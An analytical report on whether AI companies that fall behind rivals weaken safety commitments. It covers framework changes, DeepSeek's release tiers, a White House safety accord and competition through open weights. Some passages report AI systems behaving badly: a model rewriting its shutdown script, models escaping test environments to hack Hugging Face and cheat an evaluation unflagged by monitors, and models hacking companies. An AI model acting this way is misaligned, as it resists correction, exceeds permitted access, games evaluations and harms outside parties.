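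Google released models faster after it had caught up. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks, following more than seven months without a new model above the Flash class. The faster pace doesn't show that Google cut testing, since a company can build several versions from the same underlying work. Google also limited Argon and Carbon to selected users at first. But judging haste by the number of releases would make Google look more careful when it was behind.

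### Rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules refer directly to their competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

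OpenAI doesn't have to be behind to use this clause, since a weaker company's release could trigger it if the system were dangerous enough.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it couldn't make a more dangerous model safe enough. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, weakened that promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic would now delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

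Under the new policy, Anthropic may have to slow down if it is ahead, but it can continue at the same level of danger if it is behind. This is close to the advice drawn from some race models, since a leader has more room to pause. But the policy also gives the company an incentive to doubt that it is leading, and it could easily defend that doubt if rankings disagreed.

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Three of the four companies were the top performers in the institute's safety index. This may be partly because companies without a pledge have none to weaken. At the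 time, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no safety framework.

DeepSeek published an AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes a system that compares each new model with rivals' models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| DeepSeek's tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
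|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient margin of safety |

DeepSeek applies its tiers to each area separately, but overall scores can illustrate how they work. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best open-weight model scored 337 and the best closed model 368, so a DeepSeek model scoring 350 would fall in the middle tier. If a rival released an open-weight model scoring 355 before DeepSeek released its own, DeepSeek's model would drop to the lowest tier, even though it would be just as capable of doing harm.

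Heavy scrutiny of a model weaker than those people can already download would arguably achieve little, because the model adds little to the danger. But one careless release could set off others, as Williams and colleagues warned.

The policy clearly tightens the rules for DeepSeek itself. Before the company releases a model openly, it must test the model without the filters that protect its online service. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for online use no longer implies approval to release the weights. An outside evaluation by Concordia AI had just found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and 12% with them.

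The companies explained these decisions in quite different ways.

| Company and date | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards after a rival's risky release | A rival's release could change the risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Weakened its promise to pause | Rivals would carry on regardless |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Removed cyberattack material | To limit misuse |
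| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delayed training its next model | To improve security and alignment |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Set release tiers by comparison with rivals | To manage risk while keeping the benefits of openness |

Only the leaders mentioned competitors when they loosened a rule. No company said it was taking more risk because it had fallen behind, but that is weak evidence that none did, since admitting it would be bad for business.

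### Google, Meta and xAI over time

Comparing one company at different ranks holds its founders, country and culture roughly constant. Google is the closest to a useful test. Its safety grade was C in both December 2025 and July 2026, but the evidence for the second grade ends in early June, so it covers only the start of Google's fall in rank. In that period, Google extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but it also weakened its pledge to pause. OpenAI, which stayed at the front, weakened its own pledge too, and its safety grade dropped. So there is no sign that Google loosened its rules more than OpenAI did.

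Meta's grade rose from D to D+, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. The institute's reviewers credited it with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can discourage former staff from speaking up. Meta trailed at both dates, so its record shows that a company can improve its safety work without first catching up, but not the effect of losing a lead. Legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union may have helped, since five companies updated their frameworks as the deadlines approached.

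xAI fits the prediction best at first sight. It fell from fourth place to seventh on safety, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found nothing in its procedures that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

But xAI was also casual about safety when it had the top-ranked model, so being behind probably doesn't explain its habits. Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first in July 2025, and xAI launched it without the usual safety report, then published a short one in August. TechCrunch reported in July that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company's approach to safety.

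### The leaders' own record

The most serious incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened at leading AI developers. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that also lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

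Neither a lack of money nor being behind seems to have been the problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes strong commercial pressure on the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they could justify only with steadily better models.

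These incidents don't prove that leaders are more careless than trailing companies. A weaker model might have failed to break out of the same test. Leaders also look harder for such failures and publish more of what they find. A company that doesn't monitor its models could have an incident without knowing it.

Leading developers have also announced the most notable acts of restraint. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Earlier that month, OpenAI said it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

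Anthropic's delay is unusual because it didn't depend on what its rivals did. In July, the Future of Life Institute had complained that companies calling for a slowdown would act only if their rivals did too. However, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research throughout, so it gave up much less than six weeks of progress.

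A delay by a leading company also fits the idea that companies with a lead lose less by being cautious. But Anthropic's leaders had advocated slowing down for some time, and the company had weakened its pause promise nine months before the delay, so rank is only one possible explanation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders and trailing companies accepted the same safety terms. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

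- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

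It contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, it therefore doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from arriving early. The audits could still make a fast race somewhat safer if they led companies to put more effort into safety.

The White House AI safety accord would require the most from signers that are behind. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the participants already followed several of the practices. Judging by its grade, xAI would have to build much of the system from scratch. If it does so while still behind, that would count against the idea that rank drives its behaviour. Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers didn't sign, so the accord doesn't cover most of the companies that release open weights.

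### Cheaper ways to catch up

A trailing developer can also compete on price. Gemini 4 Neon, run with Google's coding software, cost an average of $6.86 per task on Artificial Analysis's coding tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $12.61 and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $15.47, with about the same scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model at 60% of the price. Many customers don't need the best model, so a trailing developer can still win their business.

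Releasing open weights also helps trailing developers reach a wide audience at little expense, because other firms can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and build products around it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. They warn that cheap open models could badly damage the leaders' profits. If they are right, trailing companies may increase the pressure on leaders to hurry, even without cutting any safety work themselves.

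Developers that are behind can also imitate a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copying brings fairly predictable progress, so it is not much of a gamble, but it can still create danger because the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

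These strategies weaken the link between a developer's rank and its willingness to cut safety work. A developer that can stay in business by charging lower prices or releasing open models has less need to skip a safety test than one that earns nothing unless it comes first.

### Other differences between the companies

Founders' views are an obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic's leaders have long warned about catastrophic risks, while Mistral's have tended to dismiss them. Both groups would probably run their companies much as they do now if the companies swapped places in the rankings.

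Money and staff also matter, because a company needs specialists to test for biological or hacking risks, but they can't explain all the differences in scores. Meta has ample money but scores far below Google, and xAI failed despite having wealthy backers. Z.ai, a small Chinese developer, scored higher than xAI.

A company's country affects both the rules it faces and what reviewers can see. The Future of Life Institute says that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership on safety. But the three companies with failing grades included one each from the United States, China and Europe. The European company, Mistral, finished last even though European regulation is among the strictest in the world.

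The effect of open-weight release is harder to separate from the effect of rank. Once people can download a model, its developer no longer controls the filters, so the model may be less protected even if the developer tested it as carefully as a closed rival would. Hall's main example of this limit, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, is the growing use of such models. Comparing open developers only with each other seems fairer, but it could hide part of the effect of falling behind, because a company may choose open weights when it is behind and needs users.

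A trailing company may also test less because its models are less dangerous, at least until its next release. The most capable models need the most testing, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model half a year behind the frontier on hacking.

About a dozen companies is too small a sample to show which of these causes matters most. The leaders tend to be American, closed, rich and outspoken about risk all at once, with too few exceptions to separate the effects of these traits. A company's rank may also change several times while its rules stay the same, and its rules may change in response to a new law or an embarrassing incident. The most useful new evidence would be dated records of how long each developer tested each model, both when it was ahead and when it was behind.
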